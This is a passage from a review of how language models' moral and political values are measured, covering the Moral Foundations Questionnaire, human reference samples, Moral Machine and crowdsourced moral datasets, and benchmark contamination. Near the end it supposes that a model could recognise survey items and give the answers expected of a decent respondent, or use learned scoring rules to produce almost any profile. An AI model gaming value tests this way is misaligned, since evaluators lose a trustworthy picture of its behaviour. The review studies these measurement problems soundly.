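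Another problem is that a questionnaire forces the model to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when they didn't have to, and different ones again when they could reply freely. Most people who ask a chatbot about abortion get several paragraphs, which may set out both sides, and a rating of 7 out of 10 does not describe such a reply very well.

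The most probable first letter may not match the answer the model goes on to write. Wang and colleagues reported this mismatch in 2024 for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Jian and colleagues compared first-letter probabilities with written answers for their own models and found high consistency, so the mismatch seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

Surveys assume at least some connection between the values people state and how they act. Libovický gives the example of a man who says that men should do their share of the housework and then votes for parties that agree. Nothing guarantees a similar connection in a model, which might endorse equality in a questionnaire and still write job advertisements that favour men.

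*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models ranked highest in the abstract with their choices in specific scenarios. The result depended heavily on whether models could give a neutral answer. When they could decline to rank two values in the abstract but had to choose in the scenarios, the two rankings agreed much better, because the neutral option had removed weak preferences. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept choosing "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. It is therefore difficult to say how well stated values predict conduct. The scenarios were also written descriptions, and a model may act differently when it carries out a real task.

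*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models more directly about their behaviour, for example in how many of 100 similar situations they would take a certain action. It concluded that models' self-descriptions are generic. If so, a model's own account is a poor guide to how it differs from other models.

### The case for measuring anyway

Researchers who use surveys can reply that a measure doesn't have to be perfect to be useful for comparisons. Some findings have held across many changes of method. Models' answers leaned towards those of Western countries in GlobalOpinionQA in 2023 and again in the 2026 studies, which used different models, questions and measures. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers vary from run to run but stay around a stable centre, which researchers can find by repeating the questions.

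Noise also affects some comparisons more than others. When Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis with the variation in the models' answers included, the differences between countries and social groups remained, but the absolute scores varied considerably. The evidence that a model is closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact distance from either group.

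Distances to a population can also be used to rank models, as long as the differences between models are larger than the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any question on which a model's noise-to-signal ratio exceeds 1, which would have removed four of the ten questions for a typical model in their study. Libovický recommends at least 100 sampled runs and several measures, including one that compares the relations between answers. If one model is closer to a population than another on all of these measures, and under several wordings, the ranking is unlikely to come from the method alone.

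A ranking of models that holds up when the measurement is repeated could still only reflect how they fill in questionnaires, because repetition makes a measurement more reliable without showing that it measures the right thing. For monitoring, a reliable ranking may be enough to justify a closer look at a model whose answers have changed. But a developer who plans to investigate every ten-point change should first find out how much the current model's answers change when only the tone of the prompt does. If tone alone shifts them by eight points, a ten-point change in the next version is weak evidence that anything else has happened.

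## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a standard for models

Most of the comparisons so far used survey questions one at a time. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) combines answers into a score for each of five moral concerns, and researchers compare a model's scores with published human averages. The scores give a moral profile, such as strong concern about harm and little about purity. The profile depends on the quality of the human averages and on the assumption that answers group together in a model as they do in people.

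### From ratings to a profile

Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong mainly by fast intuitions that come from several distinct sources. Of these, care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals endorse care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives endorse all five more equally.

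Both halves of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* use a scale from 0 to 5. The six care items include one in the relevance half about whether someone was cruel and one in the agreement half stating that it can never be right to kill a human being. Suppose a respondent finds cruelty very relevant (4) and slightly agrees with the statement about killing (3), and her other four care answers add up to 14. Her care score is 21 out of 30, or an average of 3.5 per item.

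The questionnaire has two extra, unscored items to catch people who aren't paying attention. Respondents say whether it matters to right and wrong that someone was good at math, and whether they agree that it is better to do good than bad.

Critics argued that "fairness" mixed the idea that everyone should get the same with the separate idea that people should get what they have earned. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which replaced fairness with equality and proportionality. One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is that harder-working people should end up with more. Across 19 countries the correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.21, and in Belgium it was about zero, so the split seems justified.

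The revision was also meant to fix poor measurement outside Western countries. It has 36 items, six for each of six foundations, and drops the relevance half, which had confused some researchers and made the scores less consistent. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. Many items deliberately describe feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs. Such items suit a theory of intuition, but a model's ratings of them are hard to interpret.

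### Where the human averages come from

The original form lists the average scores of a "politically moderate American" as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity, without identifying the sample. The figures probably come from visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website that supplied much of the data used to validate the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues had 262,629 American responses from the site for one analysis, but a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. Even an early comparison of Eastern and Western cultures relied on visitors who answered in English.

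A Norwegian sample has a clearer origin. The polling company Kantar collected it from a web panel in September 2021. It contains 1,282 people and slightly overrepresents highly educated people. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report averages of 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. Care and fairness are about five to seven points above the other three.

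These answers run from 1 to 6, so the totals run from 6 to 36. Without an adjustment, Norwegians would seem to feel more strongly than Americans about every foundation. Subtracting six points from each Norwegian total brings the two sets within 1.4 points of each other. This is mildly reassuring about the American figures, although they describe moderates and the Norwegian figures describe a whole country.

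The MFQ-2 averages come from online panels of about 205 people in each of the 19 countries. Atari and colleagues published the averages in 2023 but collected the responses in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The panels matched national figures on characteristics such as age and gender, but they were not probability samples. According to the sample description, the survey in Morocco was in Spanish, which would have excluded most Moroccans.

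### How models score

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, which Abdulhai and colleagues first released in 2023, gave the English questionnaire to GPT-3 and to PaLM, an early Google model, and compared their answers with those of American samples that included YourMorals visitors. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the study found that larger models matched human values more closely. Another early study, by Pellert and colleagues, found that older models such as BERT emphasised norms usually associated with conservatives.

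Newer models mostly lean the other way. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the 30 scored items ten times each. The table converts all scores to the 0-to-30 scale.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Americans | 20.2 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
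| Norwegian panel, 2021 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Average of 15 models | 24.7 | 26.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 23.1 | 23.7 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 21.1 |

The average model's scores don't quite match those of American liberals. On the questionnaire, liberals score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). The average model scores much higher than moderates on care and fairness and only about a point lower on the binding foundations. GPT-4.1 has low binding scores like those of liberals, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scores above moderates on all five foundations, most of all on purity.

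*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) also found that three models scored higher than people on fairness and on liberty, which some versions of the theory treat as a sixth foundation. The paper suggests that models may be reproducing the ideals they infer people expect of them.

Models' scores vary much less than people's on care and fairness, but roughly as much on purity. Individual Norwegians' scores have standard deviations of 3.8 to 5.0 points. Across the models in the table's average, the standard deviation is about two points for care and fairness but almost five for purity. The model figures exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its fairness score is very imprecise.

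A single model's answers vary far less than those of different people. When Costa and colleagues repeated a question, the typical standard deviation of a model's answers ranged from 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3 for DeepSeek V3, on the 0-to-5 scale. Among Norwegians, the standard deviation is at least 0.6 points, even after averaging six answers from each person. The study used a setting that makes models' answers less random, which explains part of the gap.

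### How the choice of average changes the verdict

Choosing between the two sets of averages can change a ranking, even though they are similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are equally far from moderate Americans, with gaps that total 18 points across the five foundations, but GPT-4o is closer to Norwegians, at 17 points compared with 19. These differences are well within the noise, so they don't justify choosing one model over the other.

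The choice of comparison country matters much more when the countries are more distant from each other. On the MFQ-2's five-point scale, average purity is 2.5 in Ireland and 4.2 in Egypt, and average care is 3.0 in Japan and 4.4 in Egypt. A model that scored 3.4 on purity would look strict compared with the Irish and permissive compared with the Egyptians.

The measure of distance matters as well. Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a gap for less if people themselves differ a lot in that direction:

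*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the model's five scores, *μ* is the Norwegian averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of Norwegians' scores, which measures how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single foundation, the formula divides the gap between the model's score and the Norwegian average by the standard deviation and squares the result. A version of Google's Gemma 4 small enough to run on a laptop scored 33.0 on care, 6.3 points or 1.5 standard deviations above the Norwegian average, so care alone would give 1.5² = 2.25.

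Across all five foundations, Gemma 4 had a distance of 3.65 from the Norwegian mean, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had 6.26. The Norwegians' average squared distance from that mean is five, because there are five scores. Neither model would stand out much as an individual respondent, but as a stand-in for the Norwegian average, Gemma 4 is far off on care and fairness.

Andersen and Dichas ran each model twice, once with the scale in its usual order and once with it reversed, and used the averaged scores to calculate each model's distance. Gemma 4's distance was 5.42 for the usual order and 2.80 for the reversed order, so reversing the answer options alone nearly halved it.

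A model can also score close to human averages without really answering the questions. Andersen and Dichas used the two unscored items as an attention check, which 92% of the Norwegians passed. Three of the six models failed it but still scored close to the Norwegian averages. A program that printed 4 for every item would score 24 on each foundation, which is within four points of every Norwegian average and closer than Gemma 4 came on care and fairness.

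### Countries, languages and role-play

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba to answer the MFQ-2 as people from the 19 countries, 50 times for each combination of model and country. The human averages differed most between countries on loyalty, authority and purity, and the models tended to understate those differences. Larger models were not always closer to the human answers. Mistral's larger model was much closer than its smaller one, but Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 model was further away than its smaller one.

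The flattening varied widely between models, though. The named country made a statistically significant difference on only 2 of 36 items for Mistral's small model, compared with 34 of 36 for Qwen's. Those differences could still be in the wrong direction, so they don't show that Qwen's model got the countries right.

The models did worst on Japan, where Münker reports an average gap of 2.97 points. This is impossible on the 1-to-5 scale, because no answer can be that far from any of the Japanese averages. The reported gaps may be sums of some kind, and it is safer to treat them as a ranking than as distances. Münker also lists fairness and liberty among the MFQ-2's foundations, but the MFQ-2 measures neither. Still, a poor result for Japan is plausible, because Japanese respondents had the lowest average of all 19 countries on five of the six foundations, and models tend to endorse moral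 statements strongly.

The language of the questionnaire can also change a model's profile. Aksoy (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to multilingual models in eight languages. According to Andersen and Dichas, the profiles changed with the language, and models differed in how closely they kept to Western or English-speaking norms. A result in English is therefore weak evidence about how a model will answer in Norwegian or Arabic.

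Role-play has the largest effects. Costa and colleagues had each model answer as 100 different characters. One character raised the models' average authority score from 15 to 27 out of 30 and purity from 12 to 26. Another lowered purity to 6. Models from different companies shifted their answers between characters by fairly similar amounts, but how consistently a model repeated its answers depended almost entirely on which company made it. They think this suggests that consistency comes from fine-tuning, which is reasonable, though six companies is a small sample.

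Andersen and Dichas brought models closer to Norwegians by giving them the persona of an adult living in a Nordic welfare state. The persona, which included no scores, reduced Gemma 4's distance from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3-14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. They describe it as neutral, but it also specified a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Since the models' main error was scoring too high, some of the improvement may simply come from asking for moderation.

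The persona also affected whether one model answered properly. With the scale reversed, the smaller Qwen3-8B passed the attention check about 30% of the time without the persona and 98% with it. This makes it difficult to describe the model's own moral profile, because its answers without the persona are unreliable.

### Whether the foundations hold together

A foundation score makes sense only if its six items measure one thing, and in the Norwegian data they do so moderately well. Care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups are weaker. But the reliability of the care score, which measures how consistently its items go together, is 0.62, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

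Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested earlier versions of the theory's structure and found that none fitted well. Across five studies with 11,496 people in total, they arrived at seven foundations. Care and fairness did not change, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity also split in two. A separate British analysis suggested just two dimensions, compassion and traditionalism.

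The problem is worse across countries. A 20-item version lacked measurement invariance across 27 countries, meaning that it did not measure the same thing in the same way in all of them. The full version also lacked invariance between Iran and the United States. If a model appears closer to Americans than to Iranians on the original MFQ, or the reverse, the difference could therefore reflect how the two populations read the questions.

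The MFQ-2 does better. Atari and colleagues checked whether people with the same underlying concern would give the same answer to an item in different countries, and allowed up to 25% exceptions. Care had 5%, loyalty only just passed at 24.6%, and purity failed at 39.5%. The most striking comparisons therefore use the weakest scale, because countries and models differ most on purity.

Atari and colleagues also found that in 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster instead of dividing into individualizing and binding foundations. Describing a model's profile as "liberal", which makes sense in the United States, might therefore mean very little in Kenya.

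In the theory's defense, its founders never insisted on exactly five foundations, and the revision responded to these criticisms. The original scores also correlate with other measures as they should. For example, care scores correlate with empathy, and purity scores with religious attendance. Several teams have also replicated the difference between liberals and conservatives.

Some criticism also rests on poor measurement. When researchers reported that people's foundations were unstable over time and not heritable, Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, objected on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that they had used only two items per foundation. He endorses no version with fewer than 20 items in total. The standard formula for test length supports his objection. By that formula, cutting the Norwegian care scale from six items to two would lower its reliability from 0.62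 to about 0.35.

There is much less evidence about structure for models. Andersen and Dichas asked each item in a fresh conversation, so they could not see whether answers vary together. Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that vary together, on models' answers to personality tests and found arbitrary groupings unlike the human ones.

### Abstract principles, concrete cases and advice

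People answer the questionnaire by reporting their own principles, but according to the theory behind it, moral judgment is mostly intuitive. Clifford and colleagues therefore wrote vignettes, short scenarios that each describe a violation of one foundation. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. Survey experiments in Britain and the United States have since found that people on the left and right disagree about the questionnaire's abstract items but largely agree on which concrete acts are worse. A model with a liberal score on the questionnaire might therefore judge real cases much as conservatives do.

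In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 vignettes. The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, but they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

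At most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, the opposite of the trend in Abdulhai's early results. The human sample consisted of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 who were not representative even of that age group, although Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative. The models' lean towards care and fairness appears with both instruments, which makes it more credible, but its exact size relative to the American public is unknown.

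The vignettes also partly test whether the foundations group together as the theory predicts. Models that rated loyalty violations as serious tended to rate authority and purity violations the same way, which fits the theory. But ratings of care violations were more closely related to ratings of authority and purity violations than to those of fairness violations, which the theory does not predict. Kirgis thinks this may be because all developers try to prevent toxic output, whatever else they value.

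Even when principles and judgments agree on average, they may not match in an individual model. Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave both the MFQ and the vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to test whether language models are "moral hypocrites". Kirgis cites the study as showing a gap between the models' abstract principles and concrete judgments, as do Yu and colleagues. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) summarise it more favourably, as showing reasonable validity but low reliability.

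Jung and colleagues' own test was closer to ordinary use. They compared the MFQ scores of 17 models with the advice the models gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice upheld the relevant foundation. The scores did not predict the advice. Small changes to the wording had little effect on the questionnaire answers, but reversing the answer options changed them a lot.

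This is the most serious evidence against reading an MFQ score as a moral profile, but it has limits. With 17 models, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is about 0.48 or higher, so the study could have missed a modest link. The 150 human participants answered questionnaires and reworded versions of them, so it is still unclear how well the MFQ would predict people's advice on the same dilemmas. Even so, there is no evidence so far that the scores predict what a model will tell its users, and anyone who wants to use them for that purpose needs such evidence.

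### Looking inside the model

Yu and colleagues examined the internal activity of 14 open models, meaning the numbers a model computes while it processes text, instead of using the questionnaire. They averaged this activity over vignettes about one foundation, such as loyalty, and subtracted the average for other vignettes to get a direction associated with that foundation. The directions for different foundations were clearly distinct, and they also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Models that had only been pretrained already had these directions, and fine-tuning changed some of them.

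When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along one of these directions, its moral answers shifted as expected. So the directions affect the model's answers and don't just reflect the topic. Andersen and Dichas had less success with a method that used a single pair of sentences. Pushing Gemma 4 towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Because their method was cruder, this is weak evidence against Yu and colleagues' result.

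Yu and colleagues seem to go too far when they take the distinct directions as support for the idea that morality has several foundations, against a rival theory that reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm. Clifford and colleagues wrote the vignettes to fit the foundations, and the Reddit labels use the same categories, so a model that had only learned to tell these categories apart would produce much the same result. A model can also distinguish loyalty from authority and still give little weight to either when someone asks it for advice.

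## Crowdsourced moral judgments and who made them

Questionnaires about moral principles contain only a few dozen items. The crowdsourced collections contain verdicts on thousands or millions of concrete situations, but readers can infer little from the number of situations about how many people judged each one or who they were.

### One label or a count of judges

Suppose 100 people read about a man who secretly reads his partner's messages, and 55 of them say he did something wrong. A dataset can record a single "correct" label, usually the majority's answer (here, "wrong"), or the distribution of answers (55% to 45%).

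The single label counts the 45% minority's answer as an error. A model that always answers "wrong" therefore scores 100%, while one that reproduces the split by answering "wrong" 55% of the time scores 55%. Scoring against the distribution of people's answers reverses the ranking, because the second model matches it exactly and the first is off by 45 points. A model that always answers "not wrong" is off by 55 points, only 10 more than the model with perfect accuracy.

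Most collections have far fewer than 100 judges per item, and five is common. If 55% of the population thinks an act is wrong, the majority of five randomly chosen people will say it isn't wrong 41% of the time, so the label on a contested case is not much more reliable than a coin toss.

### What the records contain

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw drawings of a self-driving car with failed brakes and clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, gives an example in which staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible ones. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, number and social status.

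Since few visitors saw the same dilemma, the team estimated how much each factor mattered across all dilemmas. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of age is the probability of sparing young characters minus the probability of sparing old ones, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. It was 0.49. Because every dilemma spares one side, people saved the young in roughly 75% of choices between young and old. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong. Anyone can download the individual choices, which identify users only by anonymous codes.

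*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which mostly leaves out cases people disagree about. Workers in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled short scenarios through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the team kept those on which at least four of five workers agreed. The team also took longer stories from Reddit, but only those with 95% agreement among voters. It collected about 1,000 contentious cases separately.

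A four-out-of-five rule is a weaker filter than it sounds. A case that splits the population 55 to 45 would pass it 39% of the time, and a third of such cases that passed would carry the minority's label. This probably affects few items in ETHICS, because the team wanted clear-cut scenarios in the first place.

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers a one-sentence situation and asked for rules of thumb that would explain acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. In one situation, someone wants to uninvite a friend from their wedding. The dataset keeps both the rule that people who pay for a celebration can invite whomever they want and the rule that withdrawing an invitation is tacky.

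Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, from under 1% to over 90%. For most rules, this estimate is one worker's guess rather than a distribution of many people's answers. Only 400 rules have labels from 50 workers each. Among those workers, women and people in cities or Democratic-leaning states tended to expect slightly more agreement. Some labels are also inconsistent, because the team added a "probably not" option to one question after workers had labelled part of the data.

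*Scruples* (2020) keeps the votes behind each judgment. In one part of the dataset, five Mechanical Turk workers compared two actions and chose the less ethical one. All five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

The other part of *Scruples* has an average of about 20 Reddit verdicts per story, which software extracted from the comments. When the software recorded that a commenter blamed the story's author, it was right 91% of the time. It missed 14% of the comments that blamed nobody. Even without these errors, 20 votes would give a margin of error of about 22 points on an evenly split story. That figure assumes a random sample, but Reddit commenters are not one, and they can read one another's verdicts before giving their own.

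*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the Delphi norm bank, which combines Social Chemistry 101, *Scruples* and part of ETHICS with two other datasets. One of those two, Moral Stories, is built on Social Chemistry's rules. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, points out that a single Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", supplied all or much of the material for three of the five sources.

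The forum probably influenced which situations entered the norm bank more than it influenced the verdicts. About 30,000 of Social Chemistry's 104,000 situations are titles of posts from the forum, but Forbes and colleagues ignored its users' votes. The critique also reports that Delphi's developers used the *Scruples* comparisons, which paid workers had judged. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that they took only short scenarios from ETHICS.

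### Who the judges were

The Moral Machine's users chose to visit the site. Rahwan (2018) reports 2.3 million users between June 2016 and December 2017 in *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanied the published results. Only 27% of the 586,000 who gave personal details were women. The most common age was 18, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, which adds that popular YouTubers such as PewDiePie helped publicize the site.

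The worldwide results pool everyone's choices, so countries with more visitors count for more. One country had 448,125 respondents, while others had barely 100. This matters because preferences differed by region. The preference for saving the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America.

To check the effect of self-selection, Awad and colleagues weighted the American respondents to match census data on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. The players may still be unusual in other ways, but the differences between countries are plausible, since the distance between a country's Moral Machine answers and those of the United States correlated at 0.49 with the cultural distance between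 the two countries in the World Values Survey.

Much less is known about the crowd workers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* found no demographic information for the workers behind ETHICS or *Scruples*. Social Chemistry's workers were 89% white and 55% women, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The dataset had only 137 workers for 292,000 rules, an average of more than 2,000 rules per worker. The workers' personal details are not in the public dataset, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request them from its creators.

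Forbes and colleagues say they studied the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, but the rules are not labeled with this information. A model that learns from the data that something is rude has no indication that a small group of Americans made that judgment.

When workers in India relabelled some of the scenarios in ETHICS, they matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. This suggests that people in different countries agree on easy cases, although Indians who do paid tasks in English are hardly typical of India.

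### Would people rather not choose?

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons from panels that roughly matched their countries on age, sex and ethnicity. Some participants had to choose which of two groups a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Self-selection therefore does not seem to have driven the Moral Machine's main results, but a better sample can't fix a question that leaves out the answer people want to give.

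Other participants could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment preferred it. The forced choice shows which way people lean, even if they would much rather not choose by sex.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, because the first two options mentioned killing people while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate for the third option and much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. But it remained high on several of them, including 92.6% for ignoring gender and 84.7% for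 ignoring social status.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users who could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Users still favoured the young, larger groups and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. Users clearly contradicted their choices in the dilemmas only on social status, where they had saved high-status characters but said that status should not matter.

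These results agree on sex and status but conflict on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. The sliders may exaggerate the preference for the young, because each started at a position based on the user's earlier choices. At least on sex and status, a model that refuses to discriminate seems closer to what people say they want than one that reproduces the Moral Machine's results.

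### Larger models move closer to the Moral Machine

Researchers began giving Moral Machine dilemmas to language models soon after ChatGPT's release, and early tests suggested that larger models' judgments were closer to people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested this on 75 model configurations, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most models judged 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000.

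Takemoto calculated each model's nine AMCEs and their distance from the human ones:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Here *m* stands for the model's effects and *h* for people's. A model that matched people on eight factors but ignored age would have a distance of 0.49.

The distance fell in proportion to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Takemoto's simplest equation predicts a distance of about 0.7 for a typical model with a trillion parameters, which is still further from people than the imaginary model that ignores age. Size explained half of the variation between models.

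Reasoning before answering also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people. Takemoto estimates that it reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters but only 9% for one with 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025. The sizes of commercial models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them.

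Takemoto treats a smaller distance as better moral judgment and suggests that larger models would be more reliable in safety-critical uses. The measure doesn't support that, because a model can reduce its distance by becoming more willing to sacrifice people of low social status, even though the Moral Machine's users rejected this when asked directly. The trend with model size also depends on the reference dataset, since Kirgis found that larger models were mostly further from people's ratings of moral vignettes.

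### High scores in English and what they mean

In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open models on several moral datasets in six languages. They used the weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the English scores on ETHICS and the level of agreement among people (1 would be complete agreement) on *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories. The two columns use different examples and measures, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

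| Category | Models' score on ETHICS | Agreement between people on *JETHICS* |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Virtue | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Utilitarianism (judging well-being) | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Justice | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| Deontology (duties) | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.78 |

Models have little room left to improve in the commonsense and virtue categories. Their commonsense score is about as high as the Indian workers' agreement with the original labels. Justice and deontology had more room left, but none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

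A high score on ETHICS means that a model can predict the verdicts of English-speaking crowd workers on cases where they mostly agreed. It doesn't show how the model handles cases that divide people. A 2026 study by Russo and colleagues, cited by Farid and colleagues, found that models reproduce human judgments better when people agree, and that they draw on a narrower range of values than people do. The Japanese figure for utilitarianism is also a reason for caution, because where people barely agree with one another, a model that scores well may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels.

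Scores varied much more between languages on UniMoral, a newer dataset for which native speakers of each language supplied the judgments. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that translation can't be the main reason for the English advantage.

The low Hindi score may reflect how bad the models were at the task in Hindi rather than a difference in morals. On an evenly split yes-or-no task, a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. The models also didn't always score highest in English. On a dataset with Chinese labels, they did best in Russian, though with a score of only 0.51.

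A saturated benchmark can still be useful for monitoring. If a new version of a model fell from 93% to 80% on clear-cut cases, its developer would have good reason to investigate. But detecting a gradual shift on contested questions requires answer distributions, and most of those in the crowdsourced collections are too imprecise. Even for the 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 judges each, the margin of error is about 14 points when the judges split evenly, which is larger than the ten-point change that might trigger a review.

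### Whether the crowd can settle a moral question

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims based on personal features such as age. The Moral Machine's users strongly preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not decide policy, but that governments which depart from them should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills children.

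Bigman and Gray go further in their objection, imagining a version of the game that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The combined choices might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take this as evidence that the public wants racist cars, let alone that it ought to have them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raised a related problem when he told Inside Science that who should make such decisions was an interesting question.

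The dispute over Delphi was about training a model on crowd judgments to give moral verdicts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* criticised this approach and called instead for work on transparency and accountability in existing technology. It also objected that Delphi's developers hadn't released key training details, so critics had to guess what the model was trained to do. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* found that Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires, despite some inconsistencies, resembled the principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled its data.

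*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the Delphi paper, describes the norm bank as a record of crowd workers' values and doesn't endorse particular judgments as correct. Forbes and colleagues similarly present their rules as a description of social norms rather than a guide to right and wrong. Describing the data this way is a reasonable but partial defence of collecting it and comparing models with it.

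But the Delphi paper also calls the norm bank "representative of people's morality and ethics", and its sources fall far short of supporting that claim. The largely white American workers behind Social Chemistry 101 don't represent people in general, and nobody has published who labelled ETHICS or *Scruples*. People using the model can also easily miss the disclaimer. Someone who asks whether an act is wrong and gets a one-line verdict doesn't learn whose judgment it is, or whether 45% of the judges disagreed.

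## Whether models have already learned the questions and answers

Anyone can download ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Machine choices, and the World Values Survey's questionnaires and results are online. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, so a model's training data may well include this material. Contamination means that the training data included the questions, scoring rules or results later used to test the model.

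Contamination inflates a model's score on a maths test because the model has already seen the answers. The question of whether most people can be trusted has no correct answer to leak, but a model may recognise it as a survey question and give the answer expected of a decent respondent. If told to answer as someone from a particular country, it may repeat that country's published figures. Either way, its answers would be a poor guide to the positions it takes elsewhere.

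The harm depends on what the model has learned:

- The wording of the questions does little damage by itself, but it allows the model to recognise the test.
- The scoring rules show which items count towards which value, so a model that has learned them could produce almost any profile.
- Published results matter most when researchers ask a model to answer as a Jordanian, or to predict what Jordanians said. When the prompt mentions no country, the model has no particular figure to repeat.
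- Commentary includes articles about how liberals score on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, how religious Egyptians are, or which way earlier chatbots leaned. It is the hardest to exclude, because much of it is ordinary knowledge about the world.

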